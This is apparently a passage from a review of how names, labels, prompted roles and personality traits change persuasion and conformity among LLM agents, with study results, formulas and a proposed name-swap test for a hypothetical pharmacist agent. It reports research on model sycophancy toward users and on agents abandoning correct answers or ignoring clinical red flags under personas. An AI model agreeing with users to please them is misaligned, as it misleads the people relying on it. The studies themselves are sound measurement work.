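
A label can have a much larger effect when it tells an agent which answer is its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had five copies of a model answer a question, showed each copy the answer of one other, and asked for an updated answer. When the two answers differed, they recorded how often the agent switched to its peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). They then repeated the debate without labels, presenting the two answers in random order as opinions from unnamed agents.

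Their model of the debate explains why the comparison is informative. Conformity minus obstinacy is

$\Delta = \dfrac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{A}$

where each $\alpha$ is how strongly the agent already favoured that answer, each $w$ is the weight it gives to the source, and $A$ is the total weight across all answers. An agent that can't tell the sources apart has to weight them equally, which removes the second bracket. Among copies of one model, the first bracket should average zero. The fall in $\Delta$ when the labels disappear, which the researchers call the Identity Bias Coefficient, therefore measures the effect of the labels.

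On professional medicine questions, Qwen2.5 32B gave these results:

| | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the peer's answer | 80.0% | 51.2% |
| Kept its own answer | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| Difference | 60.8 points | 2.4 points |

With labels, the models favoured the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Both exceptions were Mistral 7B, which favoured its own answers on school mathematics. In one medical case, Llama 3.1 8B correctly attributed a baby's diarrhoea to a temporary lack of the enzyme lactase. With labels, it repeated its reasons but then adopted the other agent's wrong answer, although it had kept the correct one without them.

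Removing the labels also reduced harmful changes of answer by a larger proportion than helpful ones. For Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, the share of right answers it abandoned for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3% of its original level, while the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing a right one fell by 14.9%.

Some of the measured bias may come from the order of the answers. The labelled prompt always put the agent's own answer first and the peer's last, while the anonymous prompt shuffled them, and Mini-Mafia suggests that the last speaker has an advantage. Anonymity also did not always make agents neutral. On the same medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from favouring its peer by 15.1 points with the labelled prompt to favouring its own answer by 15.7 with the anonymous one. The result gives developers a reason to hide authorship when agents review one another's work,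 but it provides little evidence about whether "Maren" is a better name than "Bob", since the labels contained no names.

#### Labels that several agents share

Del Giudice and colleagues tested labels that sort agents into groups. They ran each configuration 50 times, with 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five open model families. In every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. In Leader Election, the agents succeeded when one candidate had at least three quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, they voted to remove one another until only a few were left. In a third task, they elected a leader whose answers to difficult science questions counted as the collective answers.

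Some groups saw no family labels, some saw true ones, and others saw labels shuffled so that every agent had the wrong family. The researchers then clustered the agents by whose messages their votes followed, and scored how closely the clusters matched the labels, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Without labels, the scores in the two games were between 0.02 and 0.08. True labels raised them to between 0.24 and 0.53 in Leader Election and between 0.55 and 0.76 in Exclusion. With shuffled labels, the clusters mostly followed the false families, so similar writing or reasoning among related models can't explain the split.

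The divided groups also succeeded less often.

| Task | Agents | No labels | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 88.7% | 95.0% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 82.5% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| Science questions | 9 | 81.8% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
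| Science questions | 12 | 72.2% | 64.1% | 61.9% |

Across the two games, true labels reduced average success from 96% to 81%, and groups used about 30% more rounds and 55% more text to reach a decision. The success figure leaves out Exclusion with 25 agents, which almost every group failed even without labels.

The lower scores on science questions may reflect slower agreement rather than labels persuading agents of wrong answers, because a group also failed if it could not agree on a leader in time. Still, a hospital that runs several reviewing agents has little to gain from giving them a shared surname or showing them which company made each one. The coordinating software can store that information without showing it to the agents.

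### Gender, nationality and maker

A name can suggest a gender, a nationality or a company, and any of these could cause an effect that seems to come from the name itself. In Mini-Mafia, the two male names won 55.06% of games on average and the two female names 54.66%. Costa and Vicente call this a mild gender bias, but the difference of 0.40 points is smaller than its standard error. Names of the same gender differed more, by about 1.8 points between Bob and Charlie and between Alice and Diana. Familiarity would fit the results better than gender, since Alice and Bob are stock characters in cryptography textbooks, but this is a guess based on only four names.

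Del Giudice and colleagues replaced the family names that identify an agent's maker with colours such as teal and maroon. The agents still formed groups around the labels, and in Exclusion the grouping was often stronger than with real family names, so a maker's reputation isn't necessary for the effect. None of these experiments compared names that suggest different nationalities.

All four studies put the names or labels in prompts. None trained a name into a model and then measured how easily others could persuade it, so they can't show whether months of training data about "Maren Holt" would matter more than one line of instructions.

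### Rules on renaming a model

Before renaming a rented model, a business should also check whether the maker's rules let the agent withhold which company's model it runs on, and what they require it to tell a user who asks whether it is an AI. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models covers businesses that build on them, known as operators, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers models that businesses use through its API. These rules also affect testing, because an agent that tells its peers which model it is also reveals its maker.

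### A name-swap test

To find out whether a name matters for a particular agent, a developer can change the name and hold everything else constant. For Maren, the versions might be:

| Version | Example | What a difference from "Maren Holt" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Similar name | Helen Ward | An effect of the particular name |
| Other gender | Martin Holt | An effect of gender |
| Other apparent nationality | Mei Huang | An effect of nationality |
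| Maker added | Maren Holt (Qwen) | An effect of the maker |
| Plain label | Reviewer 4 | An effect of having a personal name |

Each row needs several names, since with only one pair, a difference caused by gender or nationality can't be distinguished from one caused by something else about those two names. The test should exclude titles such as "Dr" because they also assign a role.

The two routes need separate tests. To test the name in Maren's instructions, the developer changes it only there, keeps the doctor's arguments identical and free of any name, and compares capitulation and correction rates. To test the name on her messages, the developer shows another agent a fixed set of her verdicts, some right and some wrong, changing only the sender's name, and measures how often that agent adopts the right verdicts and the wrong ones. A name that raises both rates has made Maren more influential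 without making the group more accurate. Both tests should keep the messages in the same order for every name.

Small effects require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two rates near $p$, at the usual 5% threshold, the number of independent trials for each name is roughly

$n \approx \dfrac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$

Detecting an effect as small as the one in Mini-Mafia, 2.2 percentage points at a rate of about 55%, takes around 8,000 trials per name, while detecting a 10-point effect takes about 400. Repeating a few questions thousands of times does not replace testing many different questions. The developer should decide beforehand what difference would matter in practice, perhaps 5 points, and choose the name on other grounds if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that distance of zero.

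If the developer plans to train the name into the model, the same test needs at least two trained copies. Their training conversations should be identical except for the name, "Maren Holt" in one set and "Helen Ward" in the other, and the developer should repeat each training run with several random seeds. The developer then runs the persuasion test on each copy under both names, and can attribute differences that change with the prompted name to the prompt and differences between copies that persist under both names to training.

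## Choosing a role

A role can specify how an agent should do its job, where it ranks, or both. "Compare each prescription with the patient's record, then approve it or object" gives an agent a procedure, while "You are the most senior pharmacist in the hospital" gives it only status. Job titles such as "judge" often suggest both authority and a way of working. The difference matters for persuasion because status could make an agent hold its view more firmly, and make other agents adopt that view, without making the view any more likely to be right.

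Developers can fine-tune copies of a model in separate roles, but researchers have studied these effects almost entirely with prompted ones.

### Social position

In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) tested roles that specified a social position but no procedure to follow. A system prompt assigned GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 one of five genders or one of four races, and instructed it to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities. Each agent was also told the other's persona.

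The agents did two tasks. In the problem-solving task, they discussed one of 455 graduate-level science questions, with one agent starting from the right answer and the other from a wrong one. In the persuasion task, one agent tried to change another's stance on one of 854 claims about issues such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. The researchers generated the opening answers and arguments in advance and reused them under every persona, so any difference had to come from the persona.

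To isolate one persona, they paired an agent that had it with an agent that had none, for a single round. They called the persona's pull on the other agent trustworthiness, $T$, and its resistance to the other agent insistence, $I$:

$T(p) = \dfrac{\text{cases where the agent without a persona adopts } p\text{'s position}}{\text{all cases}}$

$I(p) = 1 - \dfrac{\text{cases where } p \text{ adopts the other agent's position}}{\text{all cases}}$

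When both agents have personas, the conformity rate of $p_1$ towards $p_2$ is

$C(p_1 \to p_2) = \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,p_1 \text{ adopts } p_2\text{'s position in case } i\,]$

where the bracket counts as 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. Direction matters: $C(\text{man} \to \text{woman})$ measures how often the "man" agent comes round to the "woman" agent's view, and $C(\text{woman} \to \text{man})$ measures the reverse.

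Personas clearly affected trustworthiness. The table gives the share of persuasion cases in which the agent without a persona changed its stance.

| Persuader's persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 38.3% | 75.4% |
| White | 66.4% | 34.6% | 72.5% |
| Black | 77.5% | 47.5% | 82.1% |
| Hispanic | 76.3% | 40.2% | 79.2% |
| Asian | 78.7% | 42.8% | 79.4% |
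| Man | 71.6% | 40.8% | 76.7% |
| Woman | 77.0% | 44.6% | 80.4% |

All three models trusted the White persona less than any other racial persona in both tasks. The result for men is less consistent, because in problem-solving DeepSeek-V3 trusted the "man" persona more than any other gender persona. The absolute levels of trust mean little, since the researchers told the agent being persuaded to state its stance without justifying it, which made it much easier to sway.

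Li and colleagues also conclude that agents with male or White personas insist less on their views. Their scores support this only in part. In problem-solving, male agents were less insistent than female agents by 0.4 to 1.6 points. In persuasion, male agents were slightly more insistent than female agents on GPT-4o and Gemini, and Gemini's White agents were as insistent as those of any other race.

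When two personas interacted, the trustworthiness of one and the insistence of the other had roughly additive effects on how often the second adopted the first's stance. In persuasion on DeepSeek-V3, the least insistent gender (man) adopted the stance of the most trusted (woman) in 78.8% of cases, while the most insistent (trans woman) adopted the stance of the least trusted (non-binary) in 71.8%.

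Agents also favoured personas like their own. In 11 of 12 combinations of model, task and persona type, agents with the same persona conformed to each other more than the average pair did. The gap was widest for race in persuasion on Gemini, where conformity was 46.0% between agents of the same race and 33.7% across all pairs. The exception was race in problem-solving, also on Gemini. If a hospital gives all its reviewing agents the same background, their agreement may therefore reflect that background, and shared model labels create the same risk.

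Longer persuasive conversations did not remove the differences. After five rounds, Black agents persuaded White agents more often than White agents persuaded Black agents, by about 10 percentage points on GPT-4o and Gemini and 24 on DeepSeek-V3. In larger problem-solving groups, the direction of the difference depended on the model. Groups of six GPT-4o agents that reached agreement were right 67.9% of the time when the Black agents started with the right answer and 58.6% when the White agents did. On Gemini, the figures were 58.5% and 71.3%.

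#### What insistence hides

An insistence score doesn't show whether the agent was right to insist. Li and colleagues also report separate problem-solving scores for agents that started with right and wrong answers, and these convert into the capitulation and correction rates. For Gemini:

| Agent's persona | Capitulation rate | Correction rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 53.6% | 25.7 points |
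| Woman | 38.5% | 64.0% | 25.5 points |
| Man | 44.4% | 61.3% | 16.9 points |
| Black | 42.9% | 62.0% | 19.1 points |
| White | 49.5% | 67.0% | 17.5 points |

Every persona in the table made Gemini more likely to change its answer, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and most also made it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3's capitulation rate stayed within 4 points of its rate without a persona. There was no neutral persona such as "a person" for comparison, so the instruction to mirror someone's abilities may have affected Gemini more than the persona's gender or race did.

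### Rank, titles and track record

Jobs carry status more directly. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) prompted six models to play 14 pairs of jobs, such as school principal and teacher. On every model, the senior agent persuaded the junior one more often than the reverse. The gap was 6.1 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B (26.6% against 20.5%), 1.6 on the 70B version and 2.5 on GPT-5. These differences are small given that the GPT-5 judge matched human annotators in only about four cases in five. Swapping the ranks changed both agents at once, so the senior agent may have argued better, or the junior one may have given way more easily.

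Telling GPT-5 to show no authority bias shrank the gap between senior and junior persuaders to 0.2 points, but it also made the agent resist almost all persuasion, with success falling below 2% for both groups. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same instruction left a gap of 4.9 points.

General training, which did not teach the model a particular role, made little difference to these prompted roles. Vijjini and colleagues compared versions of Mistral 7B and found a gap of 3.4 points after supervised fine-tuning and 3.8 points after preference training.

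*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) separated a title's effect on the agent's own firmness from its effect on other agents. Two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better. The researchers took conversations in which both agents were labelled "General Public" and changed only the second agent's label, to one of nine titles. On one set of 80 examples, GPT-4o's second agent initially agreed with the first in 91.3% of cases when both were "General Public", but in 65.0% when it was an "Expert" and 53.8% when it was a "Judge". The title made the agent less likely to go along with what it had just read.

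This did not happen with DeepSeek R1 on the other set of examples, where it initially agreed in 86.7% of cases without a title and in 85.0% to 91.7% with one. Choi and colleagues also report that titles based on expertise or personal respect influenced the other agent more than formal offices did. They deliberately chose a task without right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the titled agents were right to keep their positions.

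A sensible listener would care more about how often a source has been right than about its title. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested whether models do. They showed an agent a peer's argument for a different answer, and described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. They then measured

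$m = \ln\dfrac{P(\text{peer's answer})}{P(\text{own earlier answer})}$

Changing $m$ by $\Delta m$ multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by $e^{\Delta m}$. The table gives their results as these multipliers for three small open models.

| Change in the peer's description | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person to professor, record unknown | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.21 |
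| Poor record to strong record, ordinary person | 1.75 | 2.40 | 6.72 |
| No description to professor with a poor record | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

A peer's track record affected its influence more than its title did on all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. The comparison slightly favours track record, because "strong" and "poor" are further apart than "professor" and "ordinary person". Even so, a hospital that wants other agents to weigh Maren's warnings properly would do better to report her measured accuracy than to give her a more senior title. The agents in this experiment were given only a sentence about the record, but anyone can write "strong track record" in a message, so the software has to supply the measured figure.

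### The agent that makes the final decision

An agent's role matters most when it decides for the group. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department of seven agents, whose chair ruled on 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. They generated the case reports and risk assessments once and reused them in every run, changing only the prompts of the chair and its deputy. The chair had either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one.

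Each persona had two versions. One set rules of conduct, such as requiring the autocratic chair to rule quickly and briskly reject junior colleagues' objections. The other described only traits, such as self-esteem that depends on being right, and did not mention treatment or how to run a meeting. The chair ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
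| Ruled to operate now (rules) | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| Ruled to operate now (traits) | – | 40% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Cases where all three runs agreed (rules) | 50% | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance (rules) | 25% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| Fleiss' κ (rules) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

With the evidence fixed, changing the chair's persona changed how often it chose immediate surgery, from almost never to almost always. The persona mostly affected timing, since the chair still planned surgery in 88% to 100% of rulings. The effects of the autocratic and avoidant personas kept their direction on a ten-case subset when the researchers reworded the rules, and again when they ran the chair and deputy on GPT-5.6 Terra. The consultative chair did not differ detectably from the chair with no persona.

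#### Consistency and bias

Some clinical systems treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign of reliability. By that standard, the autocratic and avoidant chairs look like a large improvement. But a chair that gives nearly the same ruling to every patient will agree with itself whatever the evidence says. If $q_k$ is the overall share of rulings of type $k$, three runs that ignored the case entirely would all agree with probability

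$\displaystyle\sum_k q_k^3$

For the autocratic chair, the agreement expected by chance is about $0.933^3 + 0.067^3 \approx 0.81$. The observed agreement was 85%, only 4 points higher, compared with 25 points above chance for the chair without a persona. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, did not rise under any persona. Bai and colleagues describe this as trading noise for bias, where bias means a shift from the rulings of the chair without a persona. Nobody has yet rated which rulings were better for the patients.

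In one case, giving the chair an autocratic persona removed the disagreement between runs, which had been a useful warning that the case was uncertain. The patient was a 75-year-old man with a worsening gait, a narrowed spinal canal in the neck, and brain scans consistent with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that can also affect walking. Without a persona, the chair reached a different conclusion in each of three runs: surgery, conservative care and more tests. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation each time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. In the published case, surgeons performed that operation, but the man's gait kept deteriorating, and they later treated the hydrocephalus with a shunt.

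#### Which parts of the persona appeared

| Chair and behaviour | No persona | Rules | Traits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autocratic: red flags left unaddressed | 50.0% | 71.8% | 50.1% |
| Autocratic: plans with a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant: ruled to investigate further first | 42% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Avoidant: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
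| Avoidant: family brought into the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

Descriptions of traits alone kept 57% of the autocratic effect on immediate surgery and 76% of the avoidant effect. They changed how soon the chair committed to a decision and how much it checked. They did not make it ignore warnings, drop the fallback plan or pass the decision to the family, even though the autocratic description included a tendency to stop weighing evidence after forming a view. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may suppress conduct that breaks clinical norms, but they did not test a model with less safety training.

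Rules also did not always produce the behaviour they described. The avoidant chair had a rule to prefer the non-operative option, but it chose conservative care in only 3% of runs and ordered more tests instead. The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, so none of these effects can be attributed to the chair's prompt alone.

### Effects on the agent's own work

A role can also change how well an agent does tasks that involve no persuasion. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) prompted GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B with 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession. The agents planned household chores, shopped online, played a card game, ran operating-system commands and queried databases.

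The largest drops in score came in the card game. DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 without a persona and 45.0 when assigned the persona of a person from Africa, a drop of 26.2 points. Qwen3's score fell from 61.7 to 37.9 with the persona of a White person. Scores on operating-system commands and database queries typically changed by 2 to 5 points.

Cao and colleagues attribute the changes to stereotypes, but their design can't establish this because they assigned each persona in a short exchange before the task, and the baseline had no exchange. All six race and origin personas lowered the card-game score on both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, as one would expect if any such exchange caused part of the drop. A baseline with a neutral exchange of the same length would have shown whether it did.

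Some of the other differences are very small in absolute terms. GPT-4o-mini's score on household tasks fell to 88% of its baseline when it was assigned the persona of a man and rose to 112% when it was assigned that of a non-binary person. The published scores for that test move in steps of 2 points, which suggests that the test has 50 tasks and that each result differs from the baseline by about three.

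Assigning an agent a prestigious job did not reliably improve its performance. In the household tasks, GPT-4o-mini did worst as a labourer and DeepSeek-V3 improved as a doctor, which fits the stereotype, but Qwen3 did best as a student and got worse as a developer. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a group's particular mix of personas had no detectable effect on its performance (p = 0.24). Telling an agent "You are a world-class pharmacist" therefore can't be relied on to make it better at pharmacy work.

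### Giving the role a procedure

There is better evidence for giving an agent a procedure than for giving it a professional label. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) kept the model fixed and varied how they specialised it. Professional labels gave no gain over having no role, while expert-guided procedures raised scores by up to 58 points on F1, a measure that accounts for both incorrect findings and missed ones. These scores measure the quality of the agent's work, so they are not direct evidence about resistance to persuasion.

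A procedure for leading a group helps in fewer situations. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) defined three leadership styles by explicit actions (explore, revise, accept and synthesise). The styles beat ordinary discussion only when the group's first majority was unreliable, the error was recoverable and the agents were not already correcting it. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, but if it holds, a chair that always reopens the discussion would waste effort on easy cases.

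The surgical simulation suggests making an agent answer each objection separately. Before each ruling, the software gave the chair a list of the red flags that could change the decision. Even the autocratic chair with rules acted on 76% of the listed flags, compared with 96% for the chair without a persona. But it left most red flags unaddressed when the count included those that appeared only in the transcript. The listed flags were also more serious, which explains some of the difference, but the safeguard is easy to add and does not depend on the agent's character.

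Agents also follow bad procedures. In the same simulation, the autocratic chair dropped fallback plans because its rules asked for short plans without elaborate contingencies. For Maren, a role with a sound procedure might read: "Check the dose against the patient's record. If a doctor objects, identify any new evidence, check it, and then keep or withdraw the warning, giving the reason." This role covers when to yield as well as when to hold firm, and it omits her rank.

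None of these experiments varied procedure and status separately while measuring both capitulation and correction. A developer could do this by testing four versions of Maren: one with no role, one with only the procedure, one with only the title "senior pharmacist", and one with both. The two tests suggested for names would show whether the title makes her harder to correct, and whether it helps her mistakes spread as readily as her correct warnings.

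## Choosing personality traits

The hospital gave Maren low agreeableness so that she would not withdraw a correct warning to avoid a quarrel. In experiments with prompted personas, disagreeable agents usually hold their positions longer than agreeable ones. But the effect is small or reversed in some models, and disagreeable agents also defend their mistakes. Much of the effect seems to come from explicit instructions about when to change an answer, which researchers often include in trait descriptions.

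### Agreeableness and sycophancy

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 open models, from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, with 275 prompted personas. Each persona was a short description of a character's work and outlook, such as a trauma therapist or a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing factories. The descriptions did not specify how agreeable the character was, so the researchers had each model rate how well 40 questionnaire statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy fitted the character, then scaled the result to an agreeableness score from 0 to 1.

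A persona's sycophancy score is the average score of its replies to 4,950 messages in which a user states an opinion, for example that schools should abolish grades, and asks for agreement. Agreement scored 1, disagreement 0, and partial agreement or disagreement 0.5. Each model also answered the same messages as a generic assistant.

On nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more. The correlation $r$, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none, ranged from 0.22 to 0.87 on these nine. The researchers also split the personas into a more agreeable half and a less agreeable half and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each half. Cohen's $d$ ranged from 0.46 to 1.28. The abstract gives a maximum of 2.33, which does not match the detailed results. The table shows six of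 the 13 models.

| Model | $r$ | $d$ | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half | Generic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 1.12 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 1.28 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | −0.33 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | −0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

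On the nine models, the more agreeable half of the personas scored only 0.02 to 0.08 higher than the less agreeable half. The values of $d$ are large because the personas' scores were close together, so they do not indicate a large change in behaviour.

Of the other four models, Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with every opinion under every persona, so no persona could raise its agreement further. Gemma 3 1B, Yi 6B and GPT-OSS 20B had negative correlations. Shah and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist the link between agreeableness and sycophancy. However, GPT-OSS is the only model in the experiment with more than 8 billion parameters, and its two halves differed by less than 0.02.

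#### Less agreement than a generic assistant

On all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the personas agreed with users less than the generic assistant did. On Llama 3.1 8B, the generic assistant scored 0.36 and the more agreeable half 0.09. The clear exception was Gemma 3 1B, whose personas agreed with users much more than its generic assistant did.

Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character gives the model an anchor. Another explanation is that a character with a job and an outlook has opinions of its own. One of the test messages claims that people who discuss their mental health at work only want attention. A trauma therapist would probably reject that claim, however agreeable she was. The researchers did not ask the personas for their opinions before the user spoke, and the questions have no correct answers, so the scores measure agreement,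 which is not necessarily sycophancy. The experiment also had no neutral character description of similar length. It shows that a persona can make a model agree less often than a generic prompt does, but not that the persona makes it more accurate.

The researchers combine both measures in a score called the Trait-Truthfulness Gap:

$\text{TTG} = (S_{\text{persona}} - S_{\text{generic}})(1 + A)$

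Here $S$ is sycophancy and $A$ is agreeableness, and a negative gap is interpreted as more truthful. When a persona's sycophancy score is below the generic assistant's, higher agreeableness makes the gap more negative. Suppose two Llama personas both have a sycophancy score of 0.10, but one has an agreeableness of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Their gaps are −0.31 and −0.47, so the more agreeable persona counts as more truthful even though both agreed with users equally often. A developer comparing personas should use the sycophancy scores themselves.

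### Instructions to be open-minded

In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, As Sami and colleagues (2025) used prompts to set both an agent's beliefs and its readiness to change them. The beliefs are listed in a "belief box", each with a strength from 1 to 5. The prompt describes how the agent should argue at each strength, from tentatively at 1 to passionately at 5. Open-mindedness also has five levels. The description of the lowest level begins "You dismiss opposing arguments without consideration", and that of the highest reads "You accept an opposing argument and change your stance."

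The researchers describe the intended effect of an argument on a belief as

$v' = v + \lambda a$

where $v$ is the belief's old strength, $v'$ its new strength, $a$ the force of the argument and $\lambda$ the agent's open-mindedness, between 0 and 1. No software calculates this. The model reads the descriptions and reports a new strength itself.

To test the levels, Bilgin and colleagues used 46 cases in which a professional might have broken an ethical rule. Each case came with two opposing arguments, one of which had won an earlier debate. The agent received one argument as its own, read the other and said whether it had changed its stance. On Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini, higher levels of open-mindedness led to more changes, although GPT-4o-mini changed its stance much less often than the other two.

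Agents changed their stance more often in both directions, from the losing argument to the winning one and the reverse. The wording of the levels may explain this, because at the highest level the agent must change its stance regardless of the argument's quality. Only levels 2 and 3 require a strong argument for a change, so they are closer to what a hospital would want from Maren.

#### Group pressure

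In another experiment, an agent started with full-strength belief in the correct answer to an exam question or the winning side of an ethics case. It then debated for four rounds with one or more agents that held the same opposing view. The table shows the share of agents that changed their belief.

| Model | Exam: 1 opponent | Exam: 3 opponents | Ethics: 1 opponent | Ethics: 4 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
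| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Larger groups clearly had more influence only on Phi-4 in the ethics cases. On the exam questions, all three models changed their beliefs less often against three opponents than against one.

Every agent in this experiment had the highest level of open-mindedness, so the results can't show whether open-mindedness makes an agent more vulnerable to a group. They do show that the instruction has limits, because agents told to accept opposing arguments still kept their correct answers on the exam questions more than 80% of the time. Bilgin and colleagues attribute this resistance to the models and to group dynamics, but the prompt also told each agent to defend its beliefs firmly. The outcome may depend on which of these conflicting instructions influenced each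 model more.

On all three models, agents arguing for a claim were also more persuasive when their belief box contained that claim at full strength than at the lowest strength. Giving Maren strong opinions could therefore make her more convincing even when she is wrong.

### Personality and ideology in moral debates

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, tested a wider range of traits on 131 personal disputes from Reddit that human judges had disagreed about. They prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B with 500 personas. Each persona had an age, gender, country, social class and political ideology, and was high or low on one Big Five trait. Pairs of agents that initially disagreed about who was to blame debated for up to five turns.

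The researchers measured how often the debates ended in consensus. Among the debates that reached consensus, they also measured self-alignment, the share in which an agent's final answer matched its first. An agent with high self-alignment had usually persuaded the other agent.

Personality and ideology had the strongest effects. Agents high in openness, agreeableness or conscientiousness reached consensus more often, and personas with high consensus rates tended to be easier to persuade. Agents low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion were more likely to keep their first answer when a debate ended in consensus. Libertarian personas reached consensus most often, and those on the libertarian left were especially likely to keep their own answer. Authoritarian personas debated longer and agreed less often. Qwen3-235B differed notably from the other three models, so these patterns may not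 apply to every model.

Maren combines high conscientiousness with low agreeableness, and in these debates those traits had opposite effects on consensus. The experiment varied one trait at a time, so it can't show which would matter more in her case.

The descriptions of the traits make the results harder to interpret. The open persona had "liberal" views, while the closed one was conservative and lacked intellect. Some of the effect of openness could therefore come from ideology, or from telling an agent that it isn't clever. The disagreeable persona was immoral, selfish and arrogant, which is very different from a reviewer who is merely willing to contradict a doctor.

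A high consensus rate is not necessarily an advantage either. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents opposing stances and different subsets of the relevant facts, then tracked which facts survived three rounds of discussion. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents lost 53% to 73% of the facts that could have changed the judgement, depending on the topic and on who could talk to whom. Groups using Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 lost 22% to 38%. A persona that makes agreement easier could help a group reach a conclusion after dropping the evidence against it.

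### Low agreeableness and the first speaker's advantage

Questions with known answers show when it is useful for an agent to keep its answer when others disagree. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three agents take turns answering 798 multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then took the majority of their final answers. Each of the ten model pairings they tested used two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. Alone, the stronger models averaged 62.3% accuracy and the weaker ones 41.3%.

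They measured the strong agent's influence on questions where the two models gave different answers when working alone:

$\text{influence} = \dfrac{\text{debates that ended with the strong agent's answer}}{\text{debates that ended with either side's answer}}$

The strong agent's influence was 79.8% when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last, and the group's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.4%. The first speaker has an advantage because it alone answers before seeing anyone else's answer, while a later speaker may abandon a correct answer before stating it. But the best position depends on the task, since detectives in Mini-Mafia did better when they spoke last. Liu and colleagues found that speaking order had no effect on consensus or confidence, but they did not test which side won.

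Xu and colleagues then kept the strong agent last and added personality prompts. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the same debate without those prompts.

| Agent with the prompt | Trait | Strong agent's influence | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low agreeableness | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong | High agreeableness | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Both weak | Low agreeableness | −4.8 | −2.4 |
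| Both weak | High agreeableness | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Strong | High extraversion | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Strong | Low extraversion | −4.1 | −2.5 |
| Both weak | High extraversion | +3.9 | +0.1 |
| Both weak | Low extraversion | +3.9 | +0.8 |

Low agreeableness restored a little under half of the influence that the strong agent lost by speaking last. One question was about what determines the choice of a standard key, the small part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Alone, the strong model correctly answered the shaft's diameter. In the debate, both weak agents first said the key's thickness, and the strong agent immediately agreed. With low agreeableness, it kept its answer and criticised theirs, and both weak agents changed to the correct answer in the next round.

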